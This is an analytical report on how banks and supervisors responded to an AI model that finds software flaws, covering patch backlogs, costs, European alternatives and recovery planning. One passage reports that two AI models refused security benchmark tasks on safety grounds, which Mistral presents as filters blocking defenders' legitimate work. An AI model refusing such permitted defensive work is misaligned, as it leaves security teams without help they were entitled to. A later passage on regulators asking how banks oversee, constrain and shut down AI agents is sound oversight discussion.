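People are still the bottleneck at several of these steps. Software can remove duplicates and send each finding to the right team, but NCC Group wants people to make the decisions, especially where a change could cause an outage. Sumeet Chabria, who runs the consultancy ThoughtLinks, wants to automate much more. He told American Banker that banks should cut the time from patch to installation "from days to minutes" wherever they can. He also called hiring more security analysts "exactly wrong" and recommended hiring engineers to automate the repairs. That may work for office laptops, where a bad patch is a nuisance, but it would be reckless for a payment system.

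### Days instead of weeks

Reuters' source said banks were making repairs at speeds they had never contemplated, in some cases patching in days what might previously have waited weeks. Clearing a whole backlog that quickly is hard. A hypothetical team that closes 100 findings a week would need 20 weeks to close 2,000. To finish in four weeks, it would need five times the capacity.

The example also assumes that no new findings arrive. If the model adds 50 a week, the original team reduces its backlog by only 50 a week and needs 40 weeks. One of Reuters' sources expected this kind of testing to go on continually, so new findings will probably keep arriving. The bank can reduce the backlog faster by closing duplicates and harmless findings without a repair, which is another reason to confirm and rank findings properly.

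Two of the sources warned that the extra work could force banks to take systems offline more often, though one said they would try to limit the disruption. Six months later, on Monday 16 November, JPMorgan had an outage that also affected other banks. Other industries had technical failures that week too.

Experts told Vicens and Anand that hurried patching had probably caused the recent disruptions. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security said that emergency patches now reached core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft alone had dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) cites a Washington Sun report in which three unnamed sources said that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency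 had given members of Congress the same explanation.

Officials were more cautious in public. Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said there was no indication so far that the outages were related. These statements don't rule out the patching explanation, because several companies can each install a bad patch in the same week without their failures being directly connected. But neither JPMorgan nor a regulator has publicly blamed a particular patch, so for that bank the explanation is plausible but unproven.

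### The price of Mythos and the position of small banks

Anthropic charged $25 for every million tokens a customer put into Mythos Preview and $125 for every million the model produced. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. That was five times the price of Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best widely available model at the time. Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, told Reuters that the price should be low enough to encourage use and high enough to fund the business.

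Suppose a bank gives the model 100 million tokens of code and other material, and the model writes 10 million tokens in return. The input costs $2,500 and the output $1,250, for a total of $3,750. At roughly ten tokens a line, 100 million tokens is enough for the model to read 10 million lines of code once. A thorough search costs more because the model rereads the same code many times as it tests its guesses. But 100 runs at $3,750 each would cost only $375,000, before any of Anthropic's $100 million in credits.

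Reuters nevertheless described cost as a barrier for smaller banks, and one of its sources said they also lacked the processing power to use the model. The model presumably runs on computers belonging to Anthropic or a cloud company, so the source probably meant the processing power needed to run the harness and the test copies of the bank's systems. The price of tokens is unlikely to be the main obstacle for most small banks. They didn't have access in May, and few could spare a team for a weekend just to learn how to use the tool.

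Reuters' sources said that the large banks with Mythos were sharing data on their findings with smaller banks to help them prepare their systems. Such warnings are most useful for products that both banks use. A small bank can't use them to find mistakes in how it set up its own network, and sharing details before a patch exists increases the chance of a leak. Reuters did not report how many small banks received warnings or how detailed the warnings were.

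Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer of the American bank Bankwell, thought a small bank could make up for some of this by deciding faster. A model that finds flaws in three hours, he told American Banker, "rewards a bank that can also act in three hours". Deciding faster helps with repairs the bank controls, but he also said the most exposed systems belonged to the companies that supply banks with core processing and online banking, and that conversations with them had barely started.

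FIS, a supplier whose software many banks use, had moved to monthly security patches by the autumn and was more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity, according to *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026). Monthly patches are an improvement for banks that used to wait longer, but they are still slow when a model can turn a published patch into an exploit within a day. Small banks also have to be able to install them every month.

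### Bank of America's 1,000 contractors

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, was among the first to give figures for the repair work. The bank had been testing Mythos since April. On 14 October he told CNBC that the bank had brought in 1,000 contractors in the second quarter "to help us do the patching work", and that they were still there in addition to "the 3,000 people we have in that area". International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* reported that the contractors worked on suppliers' software as well as the bank's own.

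ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* calculated that this was about a third more people. That much extra capacity would shorten the work in the example above from 20 weeks to 15. But the 3,000 are probably the bank's whole cybersecurity staff. Moynihan had given a similar figure in a July Bloomberg interview, *BofA’s Moynihan Joins Bank CEOs Warning About Mythos AI Risks* (2026), where he also put the bank's cybersecurity spending at more than $1 billion a year. Many of those people watch for intruders or manage access, so the number doing repairs may have grown by much more than a third. Dimon said "hundreds of people" at JPMorgan were doing such work full time, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* (2026).

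The cost is less clear than many headlines suggested. Moynihan told analysts that the bank had spent a "couple hundred million plus" in the third quarter on software remediation and anti-money-laundering controls combined. Realtid's *Bank of America tog in 1 000 konsulter för att täppa till AI-hålen*, a Swedish report, warned against reading the sum as the cost of Mythos. TechRadar did roughly that when it wrote that the bank had spent more than $100 million fixing bugs the model had found.

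The money-laundering work could well be a large part of the total. Bank of America had been overhauling those controls since late 2023, according to The Business Times' *Bank of America misses profit estimates on capital market weakness* (2026). The day before Moynihan spoke, the US Treasury announced penalties against the bank for failing to report more than $5 billion in suspicious activity. The resulting $1.2 billion charge is separate from the "couple hundred million".

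The contractors' pay gives a rough idea of the software share. If we assume each one cost the bank $200,000 a year, 1,000 of them would cost $50 million a quarter. The bank would also have paid for new software and its own employees' time. At $200,000 a year, one contractor costs about as much per week as the $3,750 scan, so finding flaws is cheap compared with paying people to fix them.

Bank of America can afford this. Observer's *Bank of America CEO Brian Moynihan Seeks Wealth Clients* (2026) put its technology budget at more than $13 billion a year, or about $3.25 billion a quarter. Even if the whole $200 million had gone on software, it would be around 6% of the quarterly budget.

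Moynihan expected the cost to fall. "Once you patch, you don't have to patch as much," he told CNBC. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, disagreed in Global Security Mag's *Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch software vulnerabilities*. He compared the idea to an Easter egg hunt, which ends when all the eggs are found, but software keeps changing and new flaws keep appearing. Moynihan is probably right that the first search of decades-old code is the most expensive. But the contractors were still at work in October, and Anthropic released a new version of Mythos less than four weeks later. Spending may well fall from its peak but stay above its level before April.

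He also warned banks to keep in mind that those who develop the software are "the people trying to sell us the services". ITPro took this to mean the AI companies, which sell the tools that find the flaws and services to deal with them. International Business Times took it as a remark about outside technology providers in general. The warning is reasonable on either reading. If a model tends to overrate the flaws it finds, as Garrity's comparison suggests, a bank should rank them itself before it pays anyone for urgent repairs.

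The contractors also create a security risk. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out in Global Security Mag that Bank of America was sharing information about its unfixed flaws with 1,000 outsiders, and that this information would be very useful to an attacker. The bank could limit the danger by showing each contractor only the flaws they are working on, but it is unclear whether it does.

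Bank of America did not disclose how many vulnerabilities it had found or patched, and Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos* (2026) noted that Moynihan did not say how serious they were. The number of contractors shows how much effort the bank made, but it doesn't measure how much safer the bank became.

### How many repairs were finished

The best public count of finished repairs is Anthropic's, for 2 November. It covers flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models found in open-source software, which banks use but mostly don't maintain.

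| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic says human review is what limits how many flaws it can report. Repairs are also slow. Maintainers had released fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and a bank may not have installed those fixes yet.

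The number of patches had risen from 421 around the end of August, an increase of about 21 a week. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years. The actual time should be shorter, because some of the reports are false alarms or not worth fixing, and because Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing some patches that maintainers had released without announcing them.

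Outsiders have had trouble checking these numbers. Garrity found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when its dashboard showed 421. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of reported flaws, after discovering many duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic has published more since then, but the banks have released no comparable figures for their own systems.

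## BNP Paribas, ING and UBS: preparing without the model

In the spring, while Bank of America was hiring contractors to repair its software, continental Europe's large banks had no Mythos findings of their own. They still had to prepare for attackers who might soon have a similar tool. ING in the Netherlands and UBS in Switzerland turned to suppliers that were testing the model. BNP Paribas, the eurozone's largest bank by assets, worked with the French AI company Mistral, which was developing an alternative.

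### Learning from suppliers

ING told S&P Global in May that it was working with selected members of Project Glasswing "to implement immediate compensating controls". It did not describe these controls. For example, a maker of network equipment might use Mythos to find a flaw in its remote login service, then tell customers to block that service from the internet while it writes a patch. The bank could do this without having Mythos or knowing exactly what the flaw is.

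ING was also reviewing the security of its suppliers and of the software those suppliers depend on. It wanted to "further compress the time between discovery and remediation", which the banks with access to Mythos were also struggling to do. ING gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether it patches in days or weeks.

Sergio Ermotti, UBS's chief executive, described a similar approach on the bank's results call on 29 April. He said UBS was in close contact with technology partners that were testing the model, and that it would be "able to implement all the necessary steps to protect our assets". He was promising more than the arrangement could deliver, because the partners could tell UBS about flaws in their own products but not in programs UBS had written itself. He was more candid about the effort, saying that the problem would remain and would need "a lot of investments and resources",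 though he gave no amount.

He also said that cyber risk was now "as important as credit and market risk". Banks have traditionally worried most about credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay, and market risk, the danger that a bank's investments lose value.

It is unclear what Ermotti's ranking means in practice. A bank can estimate next year's mortgage defaults from decades of data, but it has few serious cyber break-ins to learn from, and those attackers had weaker tools. He was probably talking about how much money and attention senior management should give cyber risk.

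Banks have good reason to rely on suppliers. Radi El Haj of the payments company RS2 pointed out in TechRadar's *Banks need to rethink resilience for the speed of an AI attack* that banks build few of their systems entirely from scratch. If a supplier finds and fixes a flaw, all its customers can install the repair, and it would be wasteful for each customer to search the same code. Jacobo Díaz García of Bankinter called Mythos a new tool for defenders too, and was sure that "everybody" would use the technology more for defence. In April a eurozone bank like his could benefit from Mythos only through its suppliers.

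But suppliers won't check a bank's own code or how it has connected their products. None of them would notice, for example, that a bank had forgotten to delete an old test account that opens both the login server and the customer database.

A bank that relies on suppliers also learns about flaws later, usually when the patch comes out and attackers learn of them too. With Mythos, it could find a flaw in a shared program before the supplier announced it, and isolate the affected machines. ING's contacts in Glasswing would be most valuable if they warned the bank before the patch came out. Suppliers have reason to be careful about giving early warnings, since each customer they tell could leak the flaw. Neither ING nor UBS said whether it received such warnings.

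### BNP Paribas and Mistral

Mistral was already helping banks find security flaws with AI before Anthropic announced Mythos. By mid-May it was developing its own cybersecurity model and discussing it with European banks, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). Mistral wanted a ready-made product it could offer more widely.

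BNP Paribas was one of several European institutions helping with Mistral's model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. The article described this as a sign that banks would put "balance-sheet weight" behind the project, but gave no sum and did not explain what the bank was contributing.

The bank's own announcement was much more general. On 26 May BNP Paribas (2026) renewed its partnership with Mistral for three years and extended it from the use of Mistral's language models to joint development. Its listed priorities were searching internal documents, checking customers' identity, and providing digital assistants for customers and staff. It mentioned "specialised models" for business and risk management, which could include a cybersecurity model, but it did not name one.

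At a joint press conference with Mistral, BNP Paribas's IT chief, Marc Camus, said that the speed and scale of repairs had changed, with "lots" of vulnerabilities discovered at once. He and Mistral announced nothing specific on cybersecurity, according to heise online's *European answer to Mythos*. Camus also thought people had focused too much on access to Mythos and forgotten that "there are other models from other firms".

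He had a point, since OpenAI had already given GPT-5.5-Cyber to several large European companies, including the Spanish bank BBVA. Weaker models could also recognise some of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a test in April by the security company AISLE, which showed eight models the faulty piece of code from FreeBSD, the operating system with the 17-year-old flaw. All eight spotted the problem, including a small model that anyone can download. But AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code, which is a large part of finding a flaw, and one of the eight then judged the faulty OpenBSD code to be safe.

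Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had a different objection to Mythos. He told the French National Assembly on 12 May that France could not let it scan the military's source code, because this would create an "irreparable dependency". Banks have a milder form of this problem. A bank that uses a model on another company's computers leaves that company holding both its code and a list of its weak points. Mensch had a commercial interest in making this argument, because he had an alternative to sell. He also called the discussion of Mythos "fear-mongering", even though Mistral was building a rival to it.

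### What Mistral released and how it compares

Mistral AI did not announce a dedicated cybersecurity model in its posts up to 24 August. That month it began offering customers other developers' models, starting with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

On 6 October Mistral previewed Large 4, a general-purpose model that it promoted partly for its security skills. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reported that Mistral released the model for download on 29 October, after tests with governments and companies led to improvements. Mistral did not name any bank among the testers, so it is unclear whether Large 4 is the model BNP Paribas helped with or whether a more specialised one is still to come.

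The independent testing company Artificial Analysis did not include Mythos when it compared Large 4 with other models, so the evidence comparing them is indirect. Both have been tested on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions. Mistral reported that Large 4 solved 93%. Mythos Preview solved all of them, according to *Section 3*, a copy of part of Anthropic's technical documentation. But Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 did too, and Anthropic considers the test too easy to distinguish the best models. Large 4 seems to be behind Mythos, but Cybench can't show by how much.

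Large 4's 81.7% on CyberGym-E2E-AA also can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 83% on CyberGym, because the tests are different. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce flaws in real open-source software, while CyberGym-E2E-AA is Artificial Analysis's own end-to-end version.

Large 4 did much worse on the other two tests in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity index, scoring 51% and 16%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Its overall score was 50, the same as a smaller Z.ai model, while a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi scored 56. These results are for the October preview, which Mistral later improved.

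Large 4 did so well on the CyberGym test partly because two of its strongest rivals, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused the tasks on safety grounds and scored 1% and 0%. Mistral argues in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they fix it, and that safety filters can block this work. Being able to use Large 4 for it is a real advantage over the ordinary version of a closed model, but less of one over Mythos, which Anthropic gives to approved users without those filters.

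The general gap between downloadable and closed models gives a rough idea of how capable Large 4 is. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best downloadable model performed about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If Large 4 is close to that level, a European bank could have a model in late October that was probably a little weaker than the one American banks had in April.

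The bank could also use the model on its private code, which suppliers cannot check. Compressed versions of Large 4 run on four to eight high-end Nvidia chips, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, and a large bank can easily afford those. The code never has to leave the bank, and no government order can switch the model off, as happened with Mythos 5 in June. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, said customers had complained that they could get only limited access to closed models for defence, or none at all.

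Attackers can download Large 4 too. Mistral's Pierre Stock acknowledged that it is "impossible to contain access" to such a model after its release. The UK's AI Security Institute calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A bank that uses Large 4 doesn't get the head start over attackers that Glasswing gave its members. But because attackers will have the model whatever the bank does, the bank has a strong reason to run it on its own code as soon as possible.

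It is unclear whether BNP Paribas uses Large 4 in this way, or whether BNP Paribas, ING or UBS has obtained Mythos since the spring. All three could have applied for it after Anthropic opened applications in October.

### ING in December: lost hours or an intruder

Daniele Tonella, ING's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg TV on 2 December that the most advanced AI models were "accelerating massively" the speed at which attackers could target a bank, and were forcing ING to change how it defended itself (PYMNTS, *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks*, 2026). One measure was to separate systems from each other, even if customers had to wait longer for new features.

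Separation prevents an intruder who breaks into the server behind a mobile app from directly reaching the payment system. The intruder needs another flaw or stolen password to get past each barrier. Separation also makes work harder for the bank's own developers. An app feature that combines card payments, savings and loans may need data from three separate systems, and engineers have to build and check a safe connection to each one.

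Tonella already believed in this approach before Mythos. He told Ciobanu (2025), in *ING’s CTO Daniele Tonella on fraud, cybersecurity, and the future of banking*, that break-ins often resulted from long chains of minor oversights. He counted separation among the basics and wanted to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. A model that can cheaply try many combinations of flaws weakens each barrier, so a bank needs more of them to keep the attacker's costs as high as before.

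His other, more drastic measure is to shut systems down "at the first smell of something not being exactly right", because ING always considers an intrusion a bigger risk than losing a service for a few hours.

A calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose a four-hour shutdown costs a bank €2 million and a serious intrusion would cost €400 million. If a shutdown reliably stops the intruder, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is more than 1 in 200, even if the alarm is almost certainly false.

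On the same figures, a bank that always shut down at odds of 1 in 200 would do so about 200 times for each attack it stopped, and its customers would lose 800 hours of service, or more than a month. Many customers would leave long before that, so the later shutdowns would cost far more than €2 million each. The cost also depends on timing, since an outage on payday does more harm than one on a Sunday night. An attacker who knew the rule could also set off alarms on purpose to make the bank take itself offline.

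Separating systems makes the rule less disruptive. If the suspicious activity is in the loan system, ING can switch that off and leave card payments running. By delaying new features, ING therefore gets more limited shutdowns as well as stronger barriers.

Waiting for proof of an attack has become riskier because some attackers now need less than three hours to gain extensive access. An analyst who spends an afternoon checking an alarm may finish too late. According to Khaleej Times, the French bank BRED shut down its online services only after the December attack had exposed customers' data, and took two days to start restoring them.

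Praveen Raina, who heads operations and technology at the Singaporean bank OCBC, puts more emphasis on responding to attacks, which he considers inevitable. He wants banks to concentrate on detecting and containing them quickly and restoring their systems, as well as on prevention. UA.News' *Singaporean bank OCBC’s technology chief calls cyberattacks a matter of time*, which summarises a Fortune article, also reports that South Korean regulators had recorded 40 incidents at 37 financial companies, including banks, in a wave of attacks since September. Researchers linked the September attacks to Artex, the AI attack tool that the FBI also warned about. This is better evidence of AI-driven attacks on finance than the BRED case, though no one has reported that Mythos was involved.

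OCBC is building a layer of AI defences around its systems because Raina thinks people can't respond as fast as AI agents attack. It also has a team that simulates real attackers. Automated defences could save the hours a human investigation takes, but they will sometimes block legitimate activity, so OCBC has to decide in advance which systems the defences may switch off without human approval.

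## What supervisors and legislators asked of the banks

Bank executives could decide how much to tell investors about Mythos, but they had less choice with supervisors, who can demand documents, inspect a bank and order it to fix the problems they find. Supervisors used these powers very differently after April. The ECB made the largest eurozone banks write action plans, while American regulators postponed some examinations so that banks could work on repairs. The Bank of England urged banks to prepare to rebuild their systems after a successful attack.

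### The ECB's letter to chief executives

The ECB started with informal questions in April, and by late May it was telling banks to repair flaws faster. Pape noted in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (2026) that American regulators had set no formal expectations by then. In June, Frank Elderson of the ECB called for urgency but not alarm, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

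On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, formally told bank chief executives to submit an action plan by 31 October. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), went to the roughly 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly, according to OKdiario's *El BCE aumenta la presión sobre los bancos* (2026). Pape (2026) notes in *ECB tells banks* that the letter also covered the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Banks that had been testing Mythos since April therefore had the same deadline as banks that had never used it.

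Buch called the change "a long-term shift in the threat landscape" and wrote that it was neither temporary nor tied to a single tool. She did not mention Mythos or Anthropic. Venkatakrishnan told the Group of Thirty something similar, whereas Dimon had called the risk temporary in May.

Each bank had to assess how the new threat affected it, then draw up a plan listing concrete measures, the money and staff they needed, the people responsible and a timetable. The plan had to cover six areas, the first four of them for the short term.

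| Area | What Buch suggested |
|---|---|
| Points of attack | List all technology, including suppliers' software; reduce and monitor whatever outsiders can reach; repair the most exposed systems first |
| Vulnerabilities and patches | Prepare for more frequent and larger batches of patches, with enough staff and a fast route for emergency changes |
| Detection | Watch access records and network traffic for signs of an intruder |
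| Management and suppliers | Check that budgets and staffing are sufficient; find out whether suppliers are ready to patch faster |
| Layers of defence | Assume that intruders will get past the outer defences; separate systems; replace or protect unsupported technology |
| Recovery | Test backups and restoration; rehearse very fast attacks; share information with other banks |

These were suggestions, so banks could choose other measures in each area. Buch set no maximum time for installing an urgent patch, but she asked banks to review their own risk limits, including those for how often they patch. Letting banks set these limits makes some sense because they can't safely patch every system at the same speed, but it also lets a slow bank set itself an easy target. Much depends on each bank's supervisory team, which was to discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress.

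Buch told banks to deal "without delay" with problems that supervisors had found in earlier inspections and in a 2024 test of cyber resilience. This may be the most expensive demand, because a bank that had planned to replace an unsupported system over several years might now have to isolate it at once or replace it sooner.

In return, the ECB gave banks some relief by postponing its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also said it would consider adjusting inspections and other work case by case.

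### After the October deadline

By early November the ECB had received the banks' answers, according to newmoney's Greek report *Τράπεζες*. The ECB said in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with eurozone finance ministers on 9 November, that it was assessing the plans and would share feedback on good practice with the industry. The plans are understandably confidential, since each one describes a bank's weak points.

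The ECB published its annual review of the banks on 19 November. Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reported that 92% of the 108 banks reviewed had deficiencies in cybersecurity, third-party risk management and IT risk controls. Nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*.

The 92% figure combines several kinds of deficiency and does not show how serious they were. It also does not measure the quality of the action plans, since those had arrived less than three weeks earlier. The poor scores are harder to discount, and they don't fit well with Sewing's assurance in April that banks were prepared, although he was speaking for German private banks and the ECB did not say which banks scored badly.

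The ECB's new orders to banks look mild beside these figures. It imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks, with about half as many measures as the year before. Only 12% concerned operational risk, compared with 33% for credit risk, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). The number fell partly because the ECB had simplified its review to concentrate on the most severe risks. New orders would also have done little for a bank that had yet to carry out the old ones. Buch promised closer follow-up where the deficiencies were worse, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026).

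The ECB also plans inspections of cybersecurity and outside suppliers, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a bank's systems with its permission. These should reveal more than a written plan can. For example, a tester may find a forgotten connection between a payment system and other systems that the bank had honestly reported as separate.

The ECB's own figures give some support to its attention to suppliers. Malicious acts made up a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at eurozone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, while about a third of cyber incidents came from suppliers, according to Income Magazine's *BCE*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters report. The period includes more than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The figures do not rule out a large attack later, but a bank that spent its whole budget on keeping out hackers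 would have neglected a more common cause of incidents.

Buch had promised a separate letter about quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that banks use. In early December the ECB was preparing to tell banks to upgrade their encryption faster and report on their progress, according to myportal.gr's *ΕΚΤ*, a Greek report citing the Financial Times. In a European Banking Authority survey of 85 banks, only 8% had a working plan for the change. Some of the specialists needed for it are presumably already working on patches.

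### Advice for smaller European firms

On 31 July, the three European supervisory authorities (ESAs), which coordinate supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets across the European Union, addressed advice to smaller banks, insurers and investment firms, which had not received Buch's letter. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) divides the advice into prevention, detection and management. It creates no new requirements, and firms can adapt the advice to their size.

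Much of the ESAs' text repeats Buch's letter, one passage almost word for word. But it adds a useful warning that firms should keep their source code confidential, because a capable model can search leaked code for flaws. This advice is awkward for a bank that wants another company's model to scan its code.

The ESAs had also begun questioning the technology suppliers they oversee as critical to the financial sector, and they expect to cover AI threats when they examine these suppliers in 2027. A small bank may gain more from this than from the advice, because a supervisor with powers over a large cloud company can make it explain how quickly it patches, which the bank can't do itself.

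In Germany, BaFin issued its own warnings about AI-enabled threats and put more resources into supervising cyber risk, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

### The American examination pause

In May the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) paused some cyber examinations of the largest American banks. The Next Web's *US regulators pause bank cyber exams*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the regulators wanted to give the banks time to fix the flaws Mythos had found. The OCC was also trying out Mythos to understand what it could do before resuming examinations of the banks' preparedness.

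There is a reasonable case for the pause. Examiners ask for documents and interviews, often from the same people who decide which flaws to fix first. They would also have been checking procedures that the banks were changing, so a bank could have spent weeks defending a monthly patching schedule it had already decided to abandon.

The pause probably saved less time than this suggests. If an examination takes up half the time of 20 specialists for eight weeks, it uses 80 weeks of work. Bank of America's cybersecurity staff of about 3,000 do about 24,000 weeks of work in that period, so cancelling the examination would free about 0.3% of their time. The relief would matter more if examiners mostly need a few senior people who are hard to replace.

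One concern is that the regulators reduced their scrutiny just as the risk was rising. A bank that patches in days instead of weeks may skip tests or give contractors more access than they need. An examiner might catch such mistakes, which managers under pressure to finish may prefer not to look for. Some experts later blamed hurried patching for outages in November, although nobody has shown that an examination would have prevented any of them.

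Officials said the delay was not a retreat from oversight, and examiners stayed involved in cyber issues. It is unclear which examinations regulators paused or for how long. The Next Web took a remark by Michelle Bowman of the Fed, that regulators would "continue to focus on critical developments", as a sign that they were not complacent. But she said this around the end of April, before news of the pause came out, so it is weak evidence about the pause.

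The relief went to the biggest banks, which also had the most staff and the earliest access to Mythos. Small banks without the model had fewer new findings to fix, but also fewer people to spare for an examination.

### Generative AI and the old rules on models

At the same event, Bowman spoke to a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators that looks for threats to the whole financial system. She said Mythos could help banks find their own flaws or help attackers exploit them. As the Fed learned more, she said, it would consider how to supervise the use of Mythos. She also doubted that the existing framework for managing risk was right for AI.

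The regulators had already acted on a similar doubt. Banking Dive reported that the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had recently amended their model risk guidance to make clear that it does not cover generative AI or AI agents.

In this guidance, a "model" is typically a calculation, such as an estimate of how many borrowers will default. If it predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 400 occur, the bank knows something is wrong with the calculation. An AI agent that reads security alarms and disconnects suspicious servers is harder to check. It may respond differently to two similar alarms, and the bank may never learn whether a server the agent disconnected was under attack.

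Leaving such systems out of the old guidance was therefore sensible, but banks still needed to know what to do about them. By October the three regulators were asking banks about such systems, in writing and in conversation. According to Khaleej Times, they asked whether banks used AI agents to identify, rank and respond to threats, and how people monitored and approved the agents' actions. They also asked whether a bank could trace an agent's decisions afterwards, stop it from exceeding its authority and shut it down, and they asked about the use of technology developed in China.

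These are good questions for a bank that wants automated defences like OCBC's, because someone has to be able to overrule an agent when it raises a false alarm, at any hour.

The regulators sent their questions to large, mid-size and smaller banks, a much wider group than the urgent meeting with bank chiefs had reached in April. But they were still gathering information and had not yet told banks what to do. A bank that admitted it had no reliable way to stop its agents had good reason to build one, but there was no detailed American standard for it to follow.

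### Maxine Waters's seven questions

Congress wanted information too, or at least its Democrats did. On 8 June Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to Jamie Dimon, Jane Fraser, Brian Moynihan, Ted Pick, Charlie Scharf and David Solomon. She complained that their banks had not briefed the committee on how they were dealing with the vulnerabilities Mythos had identified. In the letter, published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats, she asked each bank to brief the committee's Democratic staff by 3 July and to answer seven questions in writing beforehand:

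- Which regulations and guidance was the bank checking for gaps?
- What rules for responsible AI did it have before Mythos, and how was it changing them?
- How was it sharing information about vulnerabilities with the White House, the Treasury and its regulators?
- What contact had it had with the financial industry's security and crisis groups?
- What had it told members of FSOC, including any findings or recommendations?
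- What standards did it have to meet to join Project Glasswing?
- How was it, or Glasswing, making the vulnerabilities and their solutions available to other American financial institutions?

The last question was probably the most useful for small banks, because a written answer could have shown how much the large banks were sharing with them.

The question about Glasswing's standards assumed that all six banks belonged to the programme, although Anthropic had named only JPMorgan. More importantly, Waters did not ask how long the banks took to fix an urgent flaw, or how many flaws were still unfixed. Four of her seven questions were about frameworks or contacts with other bodies, which a bank can describe at length without revealing much about its security.

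Republicans controlled the committee, so Waters could ask for answers but not compel them. It is unclear whether any of the six banks replied.

### Bare-metal recovery, step by step

British supervisors put more emphasis on what happens after an attack succeeds. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told an international banking conference in Bangkok on 15 October that "it's not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through," according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). She wanted banks to consider "bare metal" recovery for their core services. Six months earlier, an industry group co-chaired by the Bank of England had said the sector was prepared.

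Her governor, Andrew Bailey, had made a similar point around the start of September in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He urged financial firms to prepare to restore critical systems and data from scratch, according to The Insider's *Глава Банка Англии призвал финансовые организации готовиться к ИИ-атакам*, a Russian report. He was especially worried about an attack on a supplier that many banks share, because it could disrupt them all at once.

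"Bare metal" means a computer with no software on it. Press reports use the phrase for two precautions. Cyprus Mail describes a system that is entirely separate from the bank's main technology and can take over if that fails. The Arabic news site elbalad.news describes rebuilding core systems from nothing. A bank could do both, running its most important services on the separate system while it rebuilds the rest.

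Suppose an intruder has taken over the administrator accounts at a bank and damaged its payment system. The bank can't simply restart its machines, because the intruder may have hidden a way back in. If it has prepared well, it already keeps clean copies of its data, programs and settings where nobody can reach them from the main network. It has also decided which services to restore first. The rebuilding might then go as follows:

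1. The bank disconnects the affected machines to stop the damage from spreading.
2. Engineers take new or completely wiped machines and install the operating system and programs from the protected copies.
3. They close the hole the intruder used and replace all passwords before connecting these machines to anything else.
4. They load the most recent copy of the data that they trust.
5. They reconstruct the transactions made since that copy, using records from payment networks and other banks.
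6. They test each service and reconnect it, starting with the most important.

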